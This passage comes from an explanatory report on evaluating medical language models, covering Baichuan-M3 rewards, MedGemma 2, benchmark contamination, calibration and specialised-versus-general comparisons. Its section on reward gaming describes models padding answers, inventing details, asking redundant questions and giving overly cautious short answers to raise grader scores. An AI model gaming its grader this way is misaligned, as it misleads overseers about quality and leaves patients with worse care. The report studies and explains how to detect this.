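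A long consultation poses another problem, because one score for the whole conversation does not show which questions were useful. M3's method multiplies the overall reward *R* by a factor *γ*ⱼ for each exchange *j*, which is 1 if the exchange is acceptable and lower if it contains a fault. It then compares the result with the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the unpenalised rewards for similar conversations:

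*A*ⱼ = (*γ*ⱼ*R* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Suppose a consultation earns a reward of 0.8, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1. An acceptable exchange gets (0.8 − 0.6)/0.1 = 2. A repeated question whose reward is multiplied by 0.1 gets (0.08 − 0.6)/0.1 = −5.2. Training can therefore discourage the repetition while still reinforcing the rest of a good consultation.

### When a model learns to satisfy the grader

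A reward only approximates good medical care. Over many rounds of training, the model produces more of whatever raises the score, including behaviour that does nothing for patients. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming. The Baichuan reports describe several forms of it and what the team changed in response.

| Behaviour | Why it pays | Baichuan's response |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers that cover everything | Each extra point may meet another criterion | A bonus for shorter answers that already score well |
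| Stock phrases and defensive templates | Rubrics based only on the question are predictable | New criteria based on faults in the model's own answers |
| Invented details | Rare details can earn the last few points | Checking claims against medical sources |
| Redundant questions to the patient | More questions cover more of the checklist | A penalty on the exchange at fault |
| Padding with true but trivial statements | The share of false claims falls | Merging similar claims and weighting them |
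| Very short, cautious answers | Fewer claims can be wrong | A weaker factual penalty while rubric scores are low |

Padding an answer with true but useless statements lowers its error rate without correcting any false claims. For example, an answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%, and adding ten true statements cuts it to 10%.

Baichuan's system checks facts by splitting an answer into separate claims and searching medical sources for each one. It saves earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with a similar meaning, which cuts outside searches by about 85%. The team acknowledges that the system may treat two claims as the same when they differ slightly in dose, and that difference can be enough to make a medical claim wrong. The system also weights each claim by how closely it resembles a sentence in the answer, which is questionable because resemblance doesn't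 measure how much the claim matters to the patient.

The formula that combines the two scores may even create a new loophole. The total reward is

*R*_total = *R*_task − *λF*,

where *R*_task is the rubric score, *F* is the weighted share of claims that the checker could not support, and *λ* rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as the rubric score goes from 0.75 to 0.95. The aim is to let the model learn to reason before punishing its factual errors. But consider two answers in which 30% of the claims fail the check. With a rubric score of 0.75, the total is about 0.75. With a rubric score of 0.95, it is about 0.65. The answer that does worse on the rubric earns more, although both are equally unreliable. Correcting the false claims would earn more still, so the loophole may not matter in practice, but a developer who copies the formula should watch for it.

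Reward gaming is hard to detect from the reward alone, which rises whether or not the model is gaming it. Plotting answer length, questions per consultation and the share of unsupported claims at each checkpoint helps. If all three rise with the reward, the model is probably just learning to score well with the grader. Developers can also look for sentences that recur in unrelated answers, and have clinicians compare early and late checkpoints without knowing which is which.

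The final test should use criteria and a grader that were not used in training. Even a new benchmark may share the reward's weaknesses. M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench's hard questions, ahead of GPT-5.2, but HealthBench uses a language model to grade answers against weighted criteria, and M3 was trained with the same kind of grading.

### MedGemma 2

The small version of MedGemma 2 scores 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). Google changed both the base model, from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, and the medical training, so the gain cannot be credited to either alone. Faisal writes only that Google trained the model on "an expanded body of clinical knowledge", so it is unclear whether the training recipe was the same as for MedGemma 1.

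The main new feature is tool calling. According to 自由時報, earlier versions were mainly for answering medical questions and interpreting images. MedGemma 2 can write a request to another program, receive the result and continue from there. Faisal describes three uses:

- The model writes database queries to retrieve a patient's history. It can use SQL, a common database language, or FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records.
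- It writes code to calculate clinical scores, which the developer's own secure system runs.
- It cites passages from sources such as PubMed or a hospital's care guidelines.

Suppose a doctor asks for the stroke risk of a patient with an irregular heartbeat. The model could query the record for the patient's age and previous diagnoses, then write a short program to add up the points in a risk score. This is safer than having the model do the arithmetic itself, but the answer still depends on the query. If an old stroke is recorded only in a scanned letter that the query misses, the score will be wrong even though the program adds correctly. Citations need a similar check, because a genuine passage may not support the claim it is cited for.

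Google reports that the 26B model scores 86.3% on MedAgentBench, a test of tool use in medicine. At that rate, the model gets about one task in seven wrong, so a hospital should start with tools that can read records but not change them. The compressed small model runs on phones at about 17 to 22 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer takes around 15 seconds, or longer if the model reasons first.

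### What Google's model cards list as untested

A model card is the developer's summary of a model's uses, test results and limits. In the *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google warns that it has not evaluated or optimized the model for multi-turn conversations. The same warning appears in Hugging Face's copy of the version 1.5 card, *medgemma-1.5-4b-it*. Developers therefore should not assume that the model's later answers in a conversation will be as good as its first.

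This warning is too broad for the 27B model, which Google tested in simulated consultations. The 4B models had difficulty following the instructions in the same test, so the warning is justified for them. MedGemma 2 is designed to use tools over several turns, but retrieving a record is a different skill from questioning a patient.

Google also warns in both cards that MedGemma may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to prompt wording. Its version 1.5 team found that changing the prompts sometimes had a significant effect on scores, and it selected prompts by hand on training and validation data. A hospital that writes its own prompts may therefore get lower accuracy than Google published. It could run the same hundred cases with several wordings and see how many answers change.

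According to the model cards, Google's safety tests used mainly English prompts. Google also advises developers to validate the model on unpublished data, in case it was trained on public test questions. Both cards say that Google has not evaluated the model on tasks involving several images. In the version 1.5 card, this statement seems to be left over from the older card, since Google tested version 1.5 on stacks of CT slices and on pairs of X-rays taken at different times.

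Developers should record which release they tested. The original MedGemma 4B model, released in May 2025, lacked a token that marks the end of an image, which slightly reduced its performance on tasks combining images and text. Google corrected this in July 2025, so results from the first two months may not match those from the current version.

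## Testing knowledge and reliability

Exams are easy to run and useful for ruling out models that know too little medicine. But scores also depend on factors unrelated to medicine, such as how the marking program extracts answers from the replies and which option is listed first.

### Saturation

The older exams can no longer rank the strongest models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four general models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese National Medical Examination, and no two of them differed significantly.

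When models score close to 100%, errors in the exam start to matter. *From Small to Large* (2026) warns that widely used test sets contain wrong labels. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a doctor who answers every question correctly scores 98%, and a model that scores higher has probably memorised some of the wrong answers.

Models have more room to improve on harder tests. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The average score was 78% on MedQA and 66% on MedMCQA, but about 24% on MedXpertQA, a newer set of expert-level questions.

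### Sampling error

MedGemma 27B's 87.7% on MedQA is an estimate, because another 1,273 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.877 × 0.123 / 1,273) ≈ 0.018.

The true figure could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 85.9% to 89.5%. Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% is inside that range, so the exam gives no good reason to prefer either model.

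An evaluator who has both models' answers can do better by counting the questions on which only one of them is right. Suppose model A alone is right on 65 questions and model B alone on 35. A leads by 30 questions, or 2.4 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of about ±2.7 points, so the lead could be chance. The paired calculation is

1.96 × √(65 + 35 − 30²/1,273) / 1,273 ≈ 0.015,

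or ±1.5 points, which makes the lead fairly convincing. Developers who publish only a total score prevent others from doing this calculation.

Scores on smaller exams have wider margins of error. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* used 655 licensing questions and gives a margin of ±4.1 points for each score. MedGemma 27B and the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B both scored 48.1% with one prompt. With another, MedGemma scored 57.3% and Gemma 52.1%. Someone who tried several prompts and reported only the best one could easily show a lead for a model that had tied under a different prompt.

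### Contamination

A model may also score well because the questions were in its training data. The standard exams have been public for years, so most large models have probably been trained on at least some of them.

Developers can search their own training data for copies of test questions. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) looked for runs of eight tokens that appeared in both its fine-tuning examples and the test questions, and found an overlap of 0.08% to 0.24%, depending on the exam. This method misses paraphrases, so the developers also compared the texts by meaning, which flagged 12 pairs. Eight shared only stock phrases such as "a 45-year-old male presents with", and the developers removed the other four from training. Neither search covered the base model's pre-training text, where a public exam is more likely to appear.

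Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they look for signs that it has seen the test questions by checking what it can recite. For *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese fact-checking benchmark, researchers gave each model the first half of a test item and compared its continuation with the real second half. The match was negligible. *From Small to Large* describes a harder task, in which the model sees only the answer options and has to reconstruct the question. A model can sometimes do this without having memorised the question, because a list of four antibiotics already suggests an infection. It may also have learned the answer to a question that it can't recite, so failure doesn't prove that the question was absent from its training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that automatic detectors also fail because of scale and changes in the kind of text they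 examine.

The most convincing way to check whether memorised questions have inflated a model's scores is to write new questions. Physicians wrote 100 for MedAgent-R1, covering guideline changes from 2025, and the model scored 73.0%, compared with an average of 75.1% on the public benchmarks. This makes a large effect from memorisation unlikely, provided the new questions were about as hard as the old ones. The paper concludes that the result rules out inflation, which is too strong because the margin of error on 100 questions is about ±9 points.

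### Reading the model's answer

The marking program can misidentify the option chosen in the model's reply. If the prompt asks for a single letter and the model writes "This patient needs reassurance", a program that looks for a letter marks the reply as wrong even when reassurance is the right option. A program that takes the last letter it finds can record "C, because A would be dangerous" as A.

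Warner and colleagues noticed in early experiments that misread replies were lowering scores. Small models and medically tuned models ignored the requested format more often than others, though even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph instead. A marking program that misreads such replies is therefore biased against medically tuned models. If it misreads 5% of replies from a model whose true accuracy is 87.7%, the score drops by more than four points, several times the gaps that papers often report as progress.

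Their solution was a program that accepts the option's letter, its full text, or both. It ignores capital letters, punctuation and leftover reasoning, and is designed to recognise negation. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, whose radiology study appears below, instead used a second language model to match each reply to an option. With either method, someone should read a sample of the replies marked wrong.

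The share of replies that the scoring program could not read is also worth publishing. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found that asking a medical model to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. The program could not read 2.1% of the reasoned replies and 1.4% of the direct ones, a difference of 0.7 points, which is much too small to explain the drop.

### The order of the options

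Some models are biased towards certain positions in the list of options. One model in the same study chose option A 45.9% of the time, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions. Such a model's score depends partly on the positions of the correct answers.

To measure how option order affects scores, Warner and colleagues ran most of the multiple-choice tests in Medmarks three times, once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled. They took the difference between each model's highest and lowest scores. Small models' scores generally varied more, but the strongest models were affected too. Because scores also vary when the order stays the same, the team repeated one small test, M-ARC, without shuffling.

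| Model | Spread with shuffled options | Spread with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

For Grok 4, most of the variation seems to come from the order. The evidence for the other two models is weaker, since three runs of a small test give only a rough idea of the spread.

The team also compared two versions of an exam called MedBullets, one with four options and one with an extra wrong option. Scores fell with the extra option, most of all for small models. Some of that drop is expected, because an extra option lowers the chance of guessing correctly. Evaluators can address order bias with little effort by running several random orders and reporting the average and spread.

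### Changing the question

Another way to test reliability is to change a question's wording or layout but not its medical content. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

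Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports 6 errors for DeepSeek's model, 18 for ChatGPT and 26 for Meta's Llama, all on the altered version. These are probably the additional questions each model got wrong after the change, not its total errors, because 26 out of 68 is 38%, the largest fall in accuracy that others cite from the study. Either way, the models differ widely. Part of the fall may come from the unusual format, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option, whereas a normal exam only requires picking the best one.

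Newer models still have this weakness. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses seven versions of questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU: the original, a "none" version, one with the right answer moved to position D, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals instead of letters, one that asks for the three wrong options, and one with no options.

| Model | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the "none" version | Right on all seven versions |
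|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

A model can't get all seven versions right more often than it gets the hardest one right, so the "none" version accounts for most of the low figures in the last column. GPT-5-mini scored at least 80.8% on each of the other six. The commercial models ran with a low reasoning budget to save money, and might score higher with a larger one.

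Medical tuning didn't reliably help. MedGemma 4B was right on all seven versions 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.3% for Gemma 3 4B, and MediPhi also did worse than its base model. Llama3-Med42-8B did better than its base model, at 12.9% compared with 8.9%.

Cocchieri and colleagues then removed the questions and left only the answer options. The three larger models typically still chose the right option 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of a model's score on an ordinary exam therefore comes from spotting which option looks like an answer.

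Microsoft researchers found something similar with medical images. For *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), they selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the picture and 37.7% without it, well above the 20% expected from guessing. When the team replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without the picture fell to 20.0%, so the original wrong options must have been helping it guess. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the picture because it usually declined to answer, which is the right thing for a doctor's assistant to do but earned no credit on the exam.

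In another test, the team replaced the picture in 40 questions with one that matched a different option, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This is worrying, although the sample is small and the new pictures may have been harder to interpret. Reordering the options had less effect. GPT-5 answered 10 fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the picture and 8 more with it, and chance could explain both changes. The team also found that newer models generally did modestly better on these tests.

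### What the format leaves out

Multiple-choice benchmarks give the model a list of possible answers, which a real patient wouldn't provide. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding this list lowered accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA and 3.9% on MedXpertQA. Rewriting the case in the first person or adding an anxious-sounding sentence had smaller effects but still changed some answers.

Exams also tend to ask for the single most likely diagnosis, while a doctor usually starts with a list of possible causes and orders tests to narrow it down. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* describes a study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases presented in stages. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models LLMs performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* reports that every model failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for the list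 of possible causes. Any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure, so a model could fail by leaving out one unlikely disease. A strong exam score is still poor evidence that a model can handle the start of a consultation.

### Calibration

A doctor can check a doubtful answer if the model indicates that it is doubtful. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into *B* bins by confidence and computes

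ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are correct and conf_b is their average confidence. Here is an example with 100 answers.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
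| High | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.13, so confidence differs from accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. The high-confidence bin matters most in practice because a busy doctor would probably accept its ten wrong answers. Studies often use more bins; *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), for instance, uses 15.

A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence is useful. The model in the example is right 68% of the time. If it gave every answer with 68% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the doctor could not use the confidence scores to decide which answers to check. Evaluators should therefore also compare the confidence of right and wrong answers.

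The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but the scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), the models gave more than 99% of their answers a confidence of 4 or 5 and none a score below 3. The scores varied too little for a hospital to use them to decide which reports need a second look.

Recent studies of models that interpret medical images suggest that neither size nor medical training fixes poor calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) made 15 comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same family. The larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested models on brain MRI scans and found that 33% to 46% of their answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. MedGemma's medical training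 made it better at detecting tumours, but its confidence was no lower when it was wrong.

### Do larger models make more confident errors?

In December 2026, Yesil reported in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* that making clinical models larger improves their average accuracy but raises the risk of high-confidence errors. The study the article is based on does not support that claim about size.

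Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 downloadable models on 200 written radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could seriously harm a patient. The team measured a model's confidence by asking it each question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and checking how often it chose the same option. An answer was "dangerously overconfident" if it was wrong, risky for the patient, and given with a confidence of at least 0.80.

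For the three Qwen3 models whose scores the paper lists individually, larger size went with fewer such answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.9% | 3.0% |

The confusion may come from another result, that the more accurate models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. They also made fewer errors, so the total number of confident errors could still fall. The researchers call their comparison of sizes descriptive because the models also differ in training data and design.

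Accuracy and safety did diverge when the team changed what the models could read before answering. These are averages over all 34 models.

| Information supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from one search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
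| Short explanation by a radiologist | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Moving from one search to a multi-step search raised accuracy by two points but increased dangerously overconfident answers from 5.7% to 8.0%, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the riskier system. The last row is an upper limit rather than a realistic option, because the radiologist wrote each explanation knowing the correct answer.

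Taking a vote over a model's repeated answers, a method called self-consistency that Google used with Med-PaLM, changed accuracy and error rates by less than one point. A majority vote among three models was no safer on average than the best of the three alone. Without outside information, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, so answers still need checking even when the models agree.

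The absolute error rates are uncertain. A second radiologist, working independently, marked 69% of the options as high-risk, while the first marked 33%. They agreed on 60% of options, not much better than chance (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Comparisons between rows are more reliable because every row uses the same labels. A few questions may also be faulty. On one, every model was wrong without outside information, and about two-thirds still chose a high-risk option when given the explanation. Another specialist should check the answer key for such questions before anyone attributes the errors to the models.

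### A checklist for a trustworthy knowledge test

- Choose an exam on which the best models still make plenty of mistakes, and have a clinician review the questions that nearly all of them miss.
- Add unpublished questions, ideally several hundred, and report that score separately.
- Fix the prompt and settings before the test, and run the base model in exactly the same way.
- Read a sample of the replies marked wrong, and publish the share that the program could not interpret.
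- Shuffle the options several times, and report the average score and the spread.
- Include a version without options and one in which "none of the other answers" is correct, and count the questions that the model gets right every time.
- Give the margin of error, and compare models question by question.
- Count the confident wrong answers, and have at least two clinicians judge which of them could harm a patient.

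## Comparing specialised models with general ones

A medical model can outperform its base model and still be the wrong choice for a hospital. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the medical model BioMed-R1-8B averages 61.3% on eight medical tests, compared with 51.5% for its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. But Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size with no medical tuning, averages 66.0%.

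Comparing a medical model with its base model lets developers measure what the medical training achieved, but hospitals need a comparison with the best general model they can use. On the evidence so far, recent medical models usually beat their base models on exams, but less reliably on hospital records. The strongest general models still beat the medical models on both.

### GPT-4 overtakes Med-PaLM 2

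Specialised models once had a clear advantage over general ones, as *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found for hospital notes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was a far stronger general model than earlier ones.

Google's Med-PaLM 2 then held the record on MedQA, with 86.5%. That November, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, beat it using GPT-4 without any medical training. With five fixed examples in the prompt, the public version of GPT-4 scored 81.4%. With a more elaborate method called Medprompt, it scored 90.2%, which is 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2 made. Medprompt works as follows:

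1. GPT-4 answers MedQA's practice questions and writes out its reasoning. A program saves the reasoning only when the answer is right.
2. For each test question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt with the saved reasoning. A question about chest pain after a long flight, for instance, might come with solved questions about blood clots.
3. The program shuffles the answer options, and GPT-4 reasons its way to an answer. This happens five times, with the options in a different order each time.
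4. The most common of the five answers becomes the final one.

Adding written reasoning raised the score by 3.4 points, while adding examples and voting over shuffled options each raised it by about 2.2 points. These figures depend on the order in which the team added the parts. GPT-4's explanations also worked better as examples than those clinicians wrote for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%).

Trying many prompts on the same questions can produce a prompt that suits only those questions. To check for this, the Microsoft team set aside a fifth of the questions in each test until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so the method was not overfitted. This check cannot detect whether OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on the questions, a risk the team acknowledged.

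In 2023, the best general model, GPT-4 prompted with Medprompt, beat the best medical model, Med-PaLM 2, at least on exams. This isn't evidence that Google's medical training failed, because the two models have different base models and nobody tried Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2. With five solved examples and no further steps, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% and GPT-4 scored 81.4%. Medprompt also needed only 5 calls per question, compared with 44 for Google's ensemble refinement. It raised scores about as much in subjects such as law and accounting as it did in medicine.

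### Head-to-head tests against the base model

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) directly compared seven medical language models, including BioMistral and two sizes of Meditron, with their base models. The tests were 13 sets of multiple-choice questions: MedMCQA, PubMedQA, two versions of MedQA and nine subjects from MMLU.

A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so the team chose prompts for each model separately. They tried 110 combinations, pairing 11 layouts with 10 sets of three solved examples, on up to 500 practice questions. Each model then took the real test with its best combination.

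The team also checked whether each difference in scores could be due to chance. They drew 10,000 random samples of the test questions, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculated the difference between the two models for each one. If the middle 95% of these differences included zero, they counted the comparison as a tie.

With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12% of the comparisons, tied 50% and lost 38%. Without examples, they won 9%. BioMistral was the only medical model that won more often than it lost in both settings, but its scores were still fairly low.

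The team then repeated the analysis less carefully, choosing the prompt to suit the medical model, giving the same prompt to the base model, and counting any higher score as a win. When the prompts contained no examples, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. Many developers had claimed improvements based on comparisons like this, or without testing the base model at all.

The losses probably overstate the decline in the models' medical knowledge. When the team restricted the output to the option letters, the share of losses with three examples fell from 38% to 15%, and the share of ties rose to 74%. Medical training had apparently made some models worse at answering in the required format without changing their knowledge much. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the medical models didn't improve because most were trained on PubMed articles, which were probably already in the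 base models' training data.

### Hospital notes and fine-tuning

An extended study by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, added three more medical models and several tests based on hospital notes. In 30 comparisons on notes with three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 27%, tied 17% and lost 57%. There were only 30 comparisons because most of the notes were too long to fit in a prompt with examples.

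Two models did much better on notes when given no examples. Clinical Camel beat its base model, Llama 2 70B, on seven of the eight tests, and the first version of Med42 beat the same base model on six. Llama 2 70B had no instruction tuning, while both specialised models were trained partly on conversations, so some of their advantage may come from having learned to respond to requests.

The team also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for the task. The medical models then averaged 1.6% higher accuracy on knowledge tests and did no better on notes. Starting with a medical model therefore offered very little benefit to a developer who plans to fine-tune anyway.

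These tests were all multiple-choice, and Jeong and colleagues accept that open-ended answers might give a different result. *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* offers some evidence that they could. Expert reviewers compared answers from GPT-4o with those from a medical model with 8 billion weights. For extracting information from clinical text, they judged the medical model's answer more factual in 35% of cases and GPT-4o's in 24%, and were neutral in 33%. The researchers had built the medical model themselves, so a repeat by another group would be more convincing.

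### Cases the models were unlikely to have seen

A medical model might have an unfair advantage on a familiar exam because its developers often train it on similar questions. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) therefore used recent case challenges, 140 from JAMA and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They expected the medical models to outperform the general ones. The table gives the medical model's score first in each pair.

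| Medical model | General model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B | 66.4% / 65.0% | 74.1% / 74.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 17.9% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 64.3% |
| Med42 70B | Llama 2 70B | 52.9% / 45.7% | 56.5% / 43.5% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 27.9% / 52.1% | 37.2% / 46.4% |
| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 12.9% / 44.3% | 4.9% / 26.8% |

Meditron's score of 4.9% is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The team had already rearranged the prompt for Meditron because its first outputs were incomprehensible. Such a low score is a good reason not to use the model, but it is a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge.

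Med42's 13-point lead over Llama 2 70B on the NEJM cases is too large to be due to chance, so medical tuning sometimes helped. However, Llama 3 8B, a general model released the following year and about a ninth of Med42's size, scored 64.3% on the same cases, eight points more than Med42.

Medical tuning reduced performance more on tasks that involve writing. OpenBioLLM 70B matched Llama 3 70B on the journal cases, but on listing a patient's current problems from clinical notes, OpenBioLLM scored 12.1 on ROUGE-L and Llama 3 scored 25.4. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, so part of this gap may reflect differences in style.

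### Medmarks: a better result for newer medical models

The models in those studies date from 2023 and 2024. In Medmarks, Warner and colleagues left out these older models and included six recent medical ones. They ranked models by win rate, a weighted average of how often a model outperforms the others, so a win rate of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of answers were right. These are the results on tests that a program can mark.

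| Medical model | Win rate | General model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B (its base) | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B (its base) | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 (its base) | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B (its base) | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | Qwen3 30B (newer) | 0.559 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B (its base) | 0.603 |

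MedGemma 1.5 4B, the sixth medical model, scored 0.376, so five of the six beat their base models. This is a much better result than Jeong and colleagues found, although AntAngelMed's lead over Ling Flash is doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper gives them nearly equal win rates of 0.489 and 0.487.

Baichuan-M2's results show how quickly a specialised model can lose its advantage. It clearly outperformed Qwen2.5 32B, but the newer general model Qwen3 30B already matched it.

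Baichuan's models did better on the open-ended tests. Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 0.476, compared with 0.413 for Qwen3 30B. Baichuan-M3 reached 0.568 and came third overall, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.471). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 0.639. This is the best evidence that a downloadable medical model can compete with leading general models. But language models graded these answers, as they had in Baichuan's training, so clinicians would have to compare the answers to establish whether it can.

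### MR-Bench: from exams to hospital records

Ren and colleagues tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion weights. On the eight exam-style tests, 12 of them beat their base models, and the exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have had faulty weights. None matched the average score of the untuned Qwen3-8B.

The team then built a harder test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 admissions in a database of de-identified hospital records, 250 from each of four periods. It has two tasks, each with eight options, and more than one option can be right. In the first, the model is given the patient's diagnoses, history and part of the prescription list, and has to choose the missing medication. Many of the wrong options are drugs that interact dangerously with the right one. In the second, it has to choose the procedures the patient underwent.

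| Model | Exam-style tests | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% | 37.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 28.5% |
| MedS³-8B (from Llama 3.1 8B) | 58.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| m1-7B (from Qwen2.5 7B) | 59.8% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 43.6% |

Qwen3-8B was also the best of the small models on MR-Bench, though its lead over MedS³-8B is too small to be meaningful. The large general models scored far higher than both, with Gemini 3 Pro at 61.3% and GPT-5 at 64.1%.

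The answer key is based on what the hospital's doctors did, so a reasonable alternative treatment counts as wrong. This may lower every model's score, but it would not explain why MedGemma scored ten points lower than Gemma. Better exam scores are a poor guide to how medical tuning affects a model's work with records.

### A medical model that sees jargon everywhere

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of it, on terms from patients' notes, which one would expect any medical model to handle well.

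In one task, Llama and UltraMedical had to choose the right definition of a term from five options. Llama scored 76.1% and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other task, they had to decide whether a word was jargon in its context. "Hydromyelia" is always jargon, while "tears" is jargon in a note about a torn muscle but not in one about crying. Llama scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%.

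UltraMedical misclassified 368 words that Llama classified correctly, and all but one of them were ordinary words that it called jargon. Llama tended to make the opposite mistake of calling jargon ordinary. UltraMedical was also more overconfident, because when it gave high probabilities, its accuracy fell further below them than Llama's did. A hospital that used UltraMedical to decide which words to explain to patients would get many needless explanations.

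Keng and Sun closed the gap by changing how much each of the model's internal components contributed to the answer, without retraining the components. Medical tuning therefore seems to have biased UltraMedical's answers without erasing what the model had learned about the terms. The study covers only one pair of models, so other medical models may not have this problem.

### A worked example: MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B

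MedGemma 4B is a good example because its base model is available and its training questions are known. The scores below come from Google's model card, except those in the last row, which come from Ren and colleagues.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Change | Practice questions in MedGemma's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | +13.7 | Yes |
| MedMCQA | 45.4% | 55.7% | +10.3 | Yes |
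| PubMedQA | 68.4% | 73.4% | +5.0 | Yes |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 67.2% | 70.0% | +2.8 | None listed |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 11.6% | 14.2% | +2.6 | None listed |
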